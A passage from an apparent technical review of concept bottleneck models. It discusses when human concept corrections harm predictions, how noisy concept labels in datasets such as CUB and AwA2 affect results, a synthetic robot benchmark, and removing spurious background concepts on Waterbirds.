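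They then built 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts. To measure how incomplete a set was, they trained a linear classifier on the true concept values and divided its loss by the loss of a classifier that used only how common each species was. The ratio ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the best set left much of the uncertainty about the species unresolved. For each set they trained three hybrid models with 32 unlabelled units: one without a loss for corrections, one with L_int, and one with L_int and a new penalty. They corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for all three.

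Training with L_int cut the mean harm from correcting all 50 concepts from 0.0198 to −0.0019 nats, so correcting them all now helped slightly on average. But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through at least one harmful state. The worst harm found from partly correcting each concept set averaged 0.0054 nats.

These harms are common but small. A rise in loss of 0.0054 nats lowers the typical probability of the true species by about 0.5% of its value. Any state that raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001 nats counted as harmful, so the 91.2% includes many negligible cases. The benefit at the endpoint is even smaller. After a person has supplied 50 true values, the typical probability of the true species is higher by only about 0.2% of its value.

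The labels may explain part of this weak response. Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, while Espinosa Zarlenga used species-level labels. Shin and colleagues had also found that corrections helped little with labels for individual photographs. Some of the measured harm may also come from wrong labels, since a "correction" based on one gives the model false information.

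Verghese and colleagues expected less complete concept sets to cause more harm. On CUB, all three measures of harm rose modestly with incompleteness. When incompleteness was one standard deviation higher, endpoint harm was 0.13 standard deviations higher, the worst partial harm 0.08 and the share of harmful orders 0.19. In the artificial data, giving the unlabelled concepts more influence increased endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but had no detectable effect on the worst partial harm.

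They suggest that partial corrections create combinations of inputs that the class predictor was not trained on. The corrected concepts may no longer match the extra channel, which stays unchanged. Such combinations can also occur without an extra channel, because correcting one concept usually leaves related concepts unchanged.

### A penalty on each harmful step

The new penalty applies to single steps along the way. If no additional correction ever raises the risk, no set of corrections can be harmful. Checking every possible step is impossible with 50 concepts, so training samples five steps for each batch of images:

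1. Choose at random how many concepts are already correct, from 0 to 49.
2. Put the concepts in random order. Set that many of them to their true values, and call this set S.
3. Compute each image's class loss, then correct the next concept i and compute the loss again.
4. If the loss rose, add the increase to the penalty. If it fell or stayed the same, add nothing.

As a formula, with ℓ for the loss on one image:

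L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

The penalty can change the class predictor and the extra channel, but it treats the predicted concept scores as fixed because the model might otherwise lower the penalty by distorting its concept predictions. On CUB, the penalty had a weight of 100, while the class loss, the concept loss and L_int each had a weight of 1.

Adding the penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful state from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the mean worst partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004 nats. Accuracy before correction hardly changed (77.9% without either loss, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both). L_int had raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and the penalty lowered it to 0.146. In the artificial data, the penalty alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did, so Verghese and colleagues recommend using both.

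About half of the correction orders still made the prediction worse at some point, although usually only slightly. Another limitation is that the orders were random, whereas a person would choose concepts for a reason, such as how uncertain they are or how easy they are to see. Harm could be more or less common in the orders people actually follow. Random orders also produce implausible combinations of concepts, so the model may be trained partly on combinations that rarely occur in use. Verghese and colleagues suggest sampling more plausible combinations and testing realistic ways of choosing concepts.

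### Less harm without better predictions

Harm is measured against the model's own predictions before correction, so it can fall because those predictions got worse. Lai and colleagues tested this by repeating the CUB experiment with 80 new concept sets built by the same procedure. They confirmed that the penalty lowered the worst partial harm in every set and hardly changed accuracy. But in every set it also raised the average loss before correction, after partial correction and after full correction.

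The change in harm can be split into two parts:

change in harm = change in loss after correction − change in loss before correction

The corrected predictions worsened by 0.0069 nats and the starting predictions by 0.0111 nats, so the worst partial harm fell by 0.0042 nats. After Lai and colleagues adjusted each model's overall confidence on validation data, the corrected predictions in this comparison were no longer clearly worse, but they weren't better either. The worse starting predictions accounted for the whole reduction in harm.

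The penalty also weakens the response to corrections. In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues fixed the starting predictions and trained only the weights that determine how corrections affect the class. With the penalty, single corrections caused 8.5% as much harm as without it, but they also produced only 9.3% as much gain.

Shrinking the model's response to corrections had much the same effect as the penalty. Lai and colleagues took the models trained with L_int alone and multiplied the effect of every correction by a constant, typically about 0.13. This matched the penalty's worst partial harm and gave a lower loss than the penalty before, during and after correction. The penalty's one advantage was that 45% of its correction orders included a harmful state, compared with 61% for the shrunken response.

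One likely reason is that the penalty is computed separately for each image, while harm is measured by the average loss. Suppose a correction raises the loss on one photograph from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers it on another from 0.9 to 0.4. The average loss falls by 0.15, so the correction is safe, but the penalty still adds 0.2 for the first photograph. In the models trained with L_int alone, corrections that lowered the average loss would have accounted for 40% of the penalty on the training images. In the models trained with the penalty, they accounted for 83%.

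Lai and colleagues also built an artificial example where every correction lowers the average loss, so there is no harm to remove. With a penalty weight of 10 or more, the best class predictor ignored all its concepts and guessed. A penalty on increases in the *average* loss would have left the original predictor unchanged.

Lighter penalties, with weights of 1 and 3, achieved only 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm seen at 100, but they did not measurably change the loss after partial corrections. Lai and colleagues also tried training on the ordinary class loss in partially corrected states, without penalising increases. This did not reduce the worst partial harm, but it lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007 nats, which makes it more useful for someone who wants the best prediction after a few corrections.

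### Updating the extra channel

The theorem and the explanation for partial harm both depend on an extra channel staying fixed while the concepts change. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) let the channel change too. In the earlier stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, correcting one concept shifts related ones. They extend this model by including the channel's unlabelled units in the same normal distribution as the concepts. If a unit tends to vary with "red wing", correcting "red wing" now changes that unit too. They also train with L_int, using the updated channel.

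On CUB with 22 concepts, this model reached 68.2% accuracy before correction, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic model without a channel and 64.8% for a concept embedding model. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concept values reached about 85%, so the model was combining the corrections with other information from the image.

Updating the channel alone was not enough. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled units from 20 to 500 and left out L_int, corrections barely changed the accuracy. With L_int, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the smaller one.

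They report average accuracy under random corrections, but not how much the predictions worsen along each order of corrections, so we don't know whether their model passes through fewer harmful states. Some updates may also be wrong. On both versions of AwA2, the first corrections slightly lowered the overall quality of the concept predictions before later ones raised it again.

In the theorem's example, the channel should flip whenever a correction flips the concept, moving in the same direction as the concept for images with U = 0 and in the opposite direction for images with U = 1. A single correlation for all images can't represent this because the two cases cancel out. Marcou and colleagues compute the correlations separately for each image, so their model could in principle learn the right update. But they caution that the learned correlations between concepts and unlabelled units may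 be weak, in which case a correction would barely change the channel.

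## Bird photographs with doubtful labels and robot images with known ones

In most of these experiments, a correction copies a label from a dataset, so a wrong label means a wrong correction. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 onwards. Of these, 72 used CUB, 22 used AwA2 and 21 used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The reviewers judged CUB's concept labels noisy, sometimes missing and partly subjective, and saw no clear practical purpose in correcting a bird's concepts.

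They instead generate pictures of robots by computer, so they know every concept value and the rule that turns concepts into classes. CLEVR-Logic, the test set for LogicCBM, also has known rules, but the robot benchmark also lets researchers vary the quality of the concepts and their labels.

### Who labelled the concepts

The five image datasets behind most of the results differ in whether the labels describe single photographs or whole classes.

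| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 312, often cut to 112 | each photograph, but many papers use one list per species |
| AwA2 | 37,322 | 50 kinds of animal | 85 | each kind of animal |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 everyday classes | 925 | each class |
| SUN | 14,340 | 717 kinds of scene | 102 | each photograph |
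| CelebA | 202,599 | depends on the experiment | 40 | each photograph |

AwA2's concept labels come from a table of animals and attributes that cognitive scientists created for papers in 1991 and 2006, and nobody looked at the photographs to assign them. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, collected the photographs from Flickr and other public sources in 2016. In the table, raccoons are "nocturnal" and hibernate, and cows are both "active" and "inactive". The nine concepts that Marcou and colleagues kept for their incomplete version of AwA2 include "fierce" and "solitary", which a person can't check in a photograph.

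For CIFAR-100, Vemuri and colleagues asked a language model for the most important features of each class and filtered the answers down to 925 concepts. The list for chairs includes "a person" and "a computer", and the list for kangaroos includes "a safari" and "Australia". These are often associated with the class but aren't part of it. If an image's concept labels are taken from the list for its class, a picture of a chair in an empty field is labeled as having "a computer".

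Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *The SUN Attribute Database*, collected SUN's labels by showing crowdworkers 48 photographs at a time and asking them to click on those with a given attribute. About 800 people took part in the first round, and the 38 most trusted workers then labelled everything twice more. When Patterson and colleagues checked about 1,200 labels themselves, they judged about 93% of them reasonable. Workers marked an activity such as "cooking" as present if it was likely to happen in the scene, even if nobody in the photograph was cooking.

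CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, and researchers build different tasks from them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the eight most evenly split labels and made every combination of them a class, which gives 2⁸ = 256 classes. The model receives only six of the eight as concepts. Even when all six are correct, four classes remain possible, so the task tests how well a model performs with an incomplete concept set.

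### Two sets of labels for the same birds

CUB's attribute labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, although Vemuri and colleagues call them expert-annotated. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the 312 attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and arranged them into 28 questions, such as one about belly colour with 15 possible answers. Wah and colleagues warned that such labels are more prone to error and personal judgement than species names.

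Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, according to Koh and colleagues. Two workers might disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous, a reddish brown. Some errors look much larger. The supplement to *LogicCBMs* includes a red belly, red wings and a blue back among its sample concepts for the black-footed albatross, a dark brown seabird. Either the labels are badly wrong or something went wrong in preparing the list.

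After their majority vote within each species, Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 concepts that at least 10 species had. Many later papers use this version, including Marcou and colleagues' 2026 paper, while others use the original labels. Both versions are called CUB, but the same photograph can have opposite labels in the two. If most photographs of a sparrow species show a striped chest, the vote marks "striped chest" as present even for a bird seen from behind.

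Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two versions agree on about 82% of the labels. Agreement rose to only 84% for the labels that workers were most certain about, so hesitant answers are not the main cause of the disagreement.

With 112 concepts, 82% agreement means about 20 disagreements per photograph. In about 13 of these, the worker marked a property as present that the species label lists as absent. This can happen when the bird is a female whose plumage differs from that of most photographed birds, or when the worker makes a mistake. In the other 7, the species label lists a property as present that the worker did not see, as with the bird seen from behind.

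Standard models match the species labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that this is suspiciously high, because a detector that reported what is visible in each photograph would match them only about 82% of the time, and a model can do better only by inferring the usual concepts from the species. The argument is sound, but 82% is not an exact limit. The workers' mistakes also lower the agreement, so a detector more accurate than the workers could exceed 82% without inferring concepts from the species.

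Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' labels for the 112 concepts. The best one reached 37.5% accuracy. LogicCBM's class predictor had reached 64% with true values, but from 312 concepts. Common concept bottleneck models reach more than 70%, so the labelled concepts alone can't account for their accuracy. These models may still use their concepts, because an image can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

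### Wing concepts detected from the head

The choice of labels also affects which part of the image a detector uses. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. They measured how often the highest-scoring patch was near the right part of the bird.

| Concepts about | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
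|---|---|---|
| the head | 80% | 59% |
| the body | 18% | 46% |

With species labels, the model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so any part that identifies the species predicts all of them, and the head identifies it well. Labelling each photograph separately reduced the problem but did not solve it. The model used the area near the tail for tail concepts only 8% of the time, and the area near the legs for leg concepts 4% of the time.

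A person correcting a concept score may use a different part of the image from the one the model used to compute it. Someone who checks a bird's wing and overwrites the score for wing colour may be replacing a number that the model computed from the beak and eyes. The class predictor has learned to use that number as evidence of the species.

A second test, on a concept embedding model trained with species labels, blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The concept's score should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than when the blur covered a random area. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using information from the blurred parts that its concept scores barely reflected.

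### Wrong labels in training

Wrong labels do more damage in training than at test time, because wrong training labels affect every later prediction. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage in training by randomly flipping a share of the concept labels. For CUB, they started from labels that give 99.8% accuracy when someone corrects every concept.

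| Share of labels flipped | Concepts correct | Species correct | Species correct after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, correcting every concept still left the model less accurate than the noise-free model was without any corrections. The detector has no influence once every concept is corrected, so the fall in accuracy from 99.8% to 53.1% must come from the class predictor. For example, "grey back" was among the five most important concepts for Le Conte's sparrow without noise, but at 40% noise the predictor gave it hardly any weight.

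Concept accuracy averaged 85.4%, but the errors were uneven. Park and colleagues identified a vulnerable group, roughly a quarter of the concepts, whose accuracy fell by more than the average. At 40% noise, the model got these concepts right only 40% of the time and the rest 99% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all in the vulnerable group.

Rarity is a likely reason. If 10% of the birds have a concept and 40% of the labels are flipped, the concept is marked present in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42% of the photographs, and only one in seven of those marks is right. For a concept that half the birds have, 60% of the "present" labels are still right. Rare concepts often distinguish a species, so losing them makes species harder to tell apart.

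Models trained on AwA2 were more robust to label noise. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered class accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%, but flipping 40% lowered it to 41.9%. On both datasets, wrong corrections also did more harm to models trained with noisy labels.

Two changes to training helped somewhat. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. It raised CUB accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss and reports that the resulting models still respond well to corrections under moderate noise. Noise of 40% badly affected these models too.

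Random flips are a simplification, because real mistakes cluster on hidden body parts and similar colours. A model can learn such mistakes as if they were correct. The experiments show how much damage label noise can do, but not how much damage CUB's actual labels cause.

### Robots with a known rule

The robot benchmark removes this uncertainty. It contains two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents, which Skirzyński and colleagues borrowed from a psychology experiment. There are 7,680 different robots, and their body parts determine their type through a points system:

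| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears | +6 each |
| pointy feet | +8 |
| knees | −3 |
| elbows | −2 |
| starting value | −16.5 |

The total becomes a probability through the sigmoid function σ:

P(Glorp) = σ(4.2 × total)

A robot with a closed mouth, a round body and antennae, but none of the other features, has a total of 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, which makes it a Glorp with a probability of 99.8%. Knees carry few points, but they can change the result in a close case like this one. If the same robot had knees, its total would be −1.5 and it would almost certainly be a Drent.

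Knees are also the hardest feature to detect. The models receive pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, and their detectors do no better than chance on knees. This imitates cases where an expert can see a feature that the model can't detect.

Skirzyński and colleagues decide which robots to correct by estimating how likely a correction is to change the predicted type. They leave a robot alone if that chance is 20% or less. "All concepts" in the results below therefore means all the concepts of the selected robots. They compare the outcome with an ordinary "black-box" network, which gets 88% right:

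gain = accuracy after correction − accuracy of the black-box network

This is a stricter test than most of the measures so far, which compare a model only with itself. If a concept bottleneck model still performs worse than an ordinary network after a person has helped it, the person's effort has produced an explanation but no advantage in accuracy.

The table shows the standard model's accuracy with several sets of concepts when every correction is right. For the last three sets, Skirzyński and colleagues used the label-free version of the model.

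| Concepts | No correction | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's own | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Found from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Found from a sample, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

With the rule's own concepts, correction raises the model from below the black-box network to 4 points above it. One correction per robot provides nearly all of this gain, since the method can pick the concept most likely to matter.

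Most of the remaining 8% error rate is unavoidable because Skirzyński and colleagues left elbows out of the concepts, although the rule uses them. Elbows determine the type of about 16% of the robots, and without them a model can get only slightly more than half of those right. Even a model that used the other seven concepts perfectly would reach only about 93% accuracy.

### The missing foot concept

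In practice, nobody gives the model builder the right concepts. The concepts in the second row of the table imitate what people might write down after looking at a sample of robots. The robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointy and five flat, but the training sample contains only six of these kinds. The observers list the six kinds as separate concepts and miss the distinction that matters, between pointy and flat feet.

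In the test, 40% of the robots have an unfamiliar kind of foot. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly 0, so the model lacks the most valuable feature in the rule. After full correction, the model classifies 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With the rule's own concepts, the figures are 91% and 93%. The missing concept thus keeps the model about 2 points below the black-box network, however many corrections a person makes.

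Models that pass extra information from the image to the class predictor could in principle make up for the gap. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three: a concept embedding model, an energy-based model and a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a distribution instead of a single number. With the sampled concepts, none beat the black-box network, and each failed for a different reason.

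The concept embedding model's embeddings recorded whether unfamiliar feet were pointy. A small classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers trained the classifier on robots with familiar feet, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90% between runs. A class predictor trained on familiar feet therefore could not reliably use the information.

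Before correction, the energy-based model was 8 points more accurate when trained without any concepts, so learning an incomplete set of them had made its image features worse. In the probabilistic model, a correction replaces a concept's representation with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and training fits these vectors to the detector. The detector couldn't recognise knees, so the two vectors for "knees" came out almost identical, and correcting that concept gave the class predictor almost no information. A weak response to correction can therefore mean that the model has no usable way to take in the corrected value.

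### Machine-labelled concepts and a control

Many concept bottleneck models use concepts that other models write or label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared model-generated labels with expert labels and found that the model-generated ones made concepts less accurate and, on some datasets, increased leakage. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that adding expert labels for a small part of the data substantially improves concept accuracy.

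On the robot images, models with machine-labelled concepts became steadily less accurate as more concepts were corrected (last three rows of the table). With CLIP's labels, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers. If the detector gave a concept a probability of 0.7, they entered "present", and if it gave 0.2, they entered "absent". This added no new information. The table gives the change in accuracy on the robots they corrected, averaged over one, three and all concepts.

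| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's own | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Found from a sample of robots | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Found from a sample, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With machine-labelled concepts, replacing the model's concept scores with its own answers did nearly as much harm as replacing them with the true ones. The damage must therefore come from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage, which any correction erases.

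Leakage is the most plausible explanation, but the control does not rule out another. In the label-free model, a correction sets the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and several extreme scores at once may be unlike anything in the class predictor's training data. Koh and colleagues suspected the same problem with their percentile values. Under either explanation, the class predictor does not use the score as a yes-or-no indicator of whether the named concept is present.

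The control is easy to run and would suit many of the earlier experiments. It also shows that some designs can lose accuracy even with good labels. With the rule's own concepts, the concept embedding model's accuracy on the selected robots fell by 16.4 points when it received its own answers, although it rose by 18.0 points with true values.

The contrast was similar on real images. On Derm7pt, a set of skin photographs with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised the standard model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On 25 CUB species with the workers' original labels, full correction raised the standard model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB figures come from a single run. On both datasets, someone choosing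 only by accuracy before correction would have picked the label-free model.

### A sensible constraint that removes the gain

Experts sometimes restrict a class predictor so that its weights agree with what they know. For example, a doctor may insist that a symptom never lowers the predicted risk of a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a plausible but wrong restriction, that having knees must not count against being a Glorp. Someone might well choose it because both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise knees.

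The true weight is negative, so the restricted model sets it to zero and ignores knees. This makes the model more accurate before correction, because the detector's output for knees was no better than chance and only added errors. But correcting every concept raises the restricted model's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, which then becomes the more accurate of the two.

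The gain from correction drops from 8 points to 1 or 2 mostly because the restricted model starts out more accurate. Under the points system, the best possible accuracy is about 93% for a model given all seven concepts and about 91% for one that doesn't use knees, so the restriction can lower accuracy after full correction by only about 2 points. The restricted model is the better choice for a system that will run without anyone checking its concepts, even though correction hardly improves it.

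### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

All the corrections so far were right. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried two imperfect correctors, each right about 80% of the time. One is a simulated expert with an 80% chance of being right on each concept. The other is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025, which answered questions about a sharper, 224-pixel picture. The table shows the standard model's accuracy with the rule's own concepts, starting from 84.5%.

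| Source of the answers | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Across this concept set and the sampled one combined, the expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model recovered only 11%. With the rule's own concepts, the language model's answers made the predictions slightly worse than they were without correction.

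The last two rows show that knees account for the difference. The language model was right about knees only half the time, and it made up for this on concepts that the detector already got right. Swapping the two correctors' answers about knees swapped their results, while swapping their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on being right where the model is wrong. A stronger language model might judge knees correctly, but it would still be of less use if the detector's errors were on other concepts that the language model judges badly.

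The expert's results also get worse with more corrections, from 88.6% with one concept to 86.0% with all of them. The first correction is usually to a concept that the detector handles badly. Later corrections replace scores that were mostly right with answers that are wrong a fifth of the time.

### Checking Sudoku boards

The second benchmark asks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The model leaves a board to a person when it is unsure, and it must be right on 99% of the boards it decides. The measure is the share of boards the model decides minus the share of concepts that people have to check.

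Without help, the standard model decided 80% of the boards, while an ordinary network was confident enough to decide only 3%. Checking up to three concepts on each uncertain board raised the work saved from 79.8% to 81.9%. Checking all 27 lowered it to 74.5%, because the extra checks took more work than they saved.

Small detection errors add up in this task. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the pictures blurrier, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. The standard model then decided 59% of the boards on its own.

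The predicted validity of some boards stayed uncertain even with every concept correct. The standard model's class predictor gave boards with two broken constraints an average probability of 89% of being valid, although a single broken constraint makes a board invalid. Correcting concepts cannot fix this, because the learned rule itself is wrong. When the rule is known, as it is for Sudoku, the model builder can enter it directly. In a separate test with 30% of the training labels for validity flipped, a model with the built-in rule lost no accuracy, while one with a learned rule lost about 5 points and the ordinary network lost about 20.

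## Waterbirds: removing background concepts from the whole model

Correcting concepts can't fix a bird classifier that counts "beach" as evidence for a waterbird, just as it couldn't fix the wrong Sudoku rule. As with the raven on grass, the detector has scored the concept correctly, so the repair has to change how much "beach" counts in the class predictor.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether a concept bottleneck makes a model less dependent on backgrounds to begin with. They created a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, using one randomly chosen kind of place for each species. In training, all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled which species went with which place, so all robins might appear on grassy plains.

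An ordinary network got the species wrong in 62.7% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% on the original backgrounds. The error was 48.2% for joint and independent concept models and 49.6% for sequential ones. Koh and colleagues attribute the concept models' lower error to several species sharing each concept. If many species have a hooked beak, hooked beaks appear against many backgrounds in training, so the detector can't rely on any one background.

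The protection was only partial. The concept models got about 8 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, twice as many as on the original backgrounds, and misidentified almost half the birds. All the concepts also described birds, whereas a list that includes "beach" gives the class predictor direct access to the background. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts does not necessarily make a model more robust.

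### Waterbirds and the worst group

Most later experiments use Waterbirds, a simpler dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images also show CUB birds pasted onto new backgrounds, but there are only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the water backgrounds as oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds as bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. In the test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water.

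Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary network reached 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. When the average weights each group by its share of the training data, errors on waterbirds on land barely lower it, because only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show them. Accuracy below 50% in any group is worse than random guessing.

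Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to as much as 86.0% by training the network to minimise the loss on its worst group. Their method requires a background label for every training photograph. A concept model with concepts such as "beach" and "forest" already produces something close to these labels.

### Removal without retraining

The simplest edit sets a concept's weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by which objects appear together. In one test, every table in the training photographs appeared with a dog, and no table in the test photographs did. Across ten such tests, removing the misleading concept from the affected class raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Also scaling up the class's remaining positive weights to restore the original sum raised accuracy to 75.0%.

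An invented example shows why the scaling matters. Suppose a model answers "waterbird" whenever this total is above zero:

total = 4 × "sea" + 1 × "hooked seabird beak" − 2

Here every waterbird has the beak and no landbird does.

| Photograph | Original total | "Sea" removed | Beak weight scaled up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird at sea | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Landbird at sea | 2 | −2 | −2 |
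| Landbird on land | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The model learned its constant of −2 when it could also use the concept "sea". Without "sea", the beak alone can't offset the constant, so the model classifies every bird as a landbird. Raising the beak's weight from 1 to 5 makes all four answers correct.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shift towards "landbird". Its model gives each concept a learned curve instead of a single weight, and the training photographs showed landbirds only on land and waterbirds only on water. Removing the background concepts raised accuracy on landbirds on water from 58.0% to 97.7%, but lowered accuracy on waterbirds from 34.9% to 11.7% on land and from 89.3% to 36.1% on water.

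They also removed "cat" from a linear model whose training photographs of beds mostly contained cats. On test photographs of beds with dogs, accuracy for the class "bed" fell from 78% to 0%. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the model relied entirely on the shortcut. But it had recognised 78% of these beds without a cat in the photograph, so the "cat" score must have supported "bed" even then. The scores are similarities between image and text, which are rarely zero, so a large weight on "cat" can act partly as a constant in favour of "bed". Losing this constant may explain the drop to 0% as much as the model's reliance on cats does.

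Removal can also work well without any adjustment. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) kept only the bird concepts in a model trained on Waterbirds without exceptions. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water. The two groups with matching backgrounds lost less than 2 points each. This model used only five concepts per class, so removal can work even with a short list of concepts, provided the remaining ones can separate the classes with their existing weights.

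Even after the background concepts are removed, information about the background can remain in the other scores through leakage, or in an extra channel. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues added such a channel to their model, removal with scaling raised accuracy by about 6 points instead of 9.

### Why ordinary retraining finds new backgrounds

Retraining can adjust the weights and the constant after a removal, but the photographs still pair waterbirds with water, so the model can come to rely on other background concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) used a post-hoc model that had relied on "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and on "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After removal and ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among its most important concepts.

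The model used only about 10 to 30 concepts from a long list, and a person could inspect only those. Once "forest" was removed, "bamboo" became the next best way to recognise the same backgrounds. A second round of marking could remove "bamboo" too, but the list contains many other plants and landscapes.

To remove background concepts from the whole model, Bénard and colleagues retrained it with only the bird concepts it had already selected. Accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.3% on waterbirds over land, and from 58.0% to 68.1% on landbirds over water. Accuracy on waterbirds over land was still below chance, so the model still relied on the background even though its concepts had suitable names.

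### How CBDebug changes the training data

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, weakens the link between bird and background in the training data before it retrains the model. It has four steps after a person has marked the spurious concepts:

1. Remove the marked concepts, but record their scores for every training photograph. These scores serve as rough background labels.
2. Give more weight to photographs whose combination of class and background is unusually rare.
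3. Blend pictures of marked concepts into some of the other photographs, without changing the class label.
4. Retrain the model on the weighted and altered photographs.

To find the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random. In the copy, a waterbird is no more likely than a landbird to have a high "beach" score. A small classifier then learns to distinguish real pairs of class and background scores from shuffled ones. If it gives a pair a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the photograph's weight is

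u = η / (1 − η)

The Waterbirds training data contain 1,113 waterbirds, and 3,554 of the 4,795 backgrounds are land. Shuffling would put about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the real data. With perfect background labels, η for a photograph of a waterbird on land is 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936, and its weight is 825 / 56 = 14.7. Repeating this calculation for the other groups gives the third column below. The last column shows the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra obtained from one person's marks.

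| Group | Training photographs | Weight with perfect labels | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

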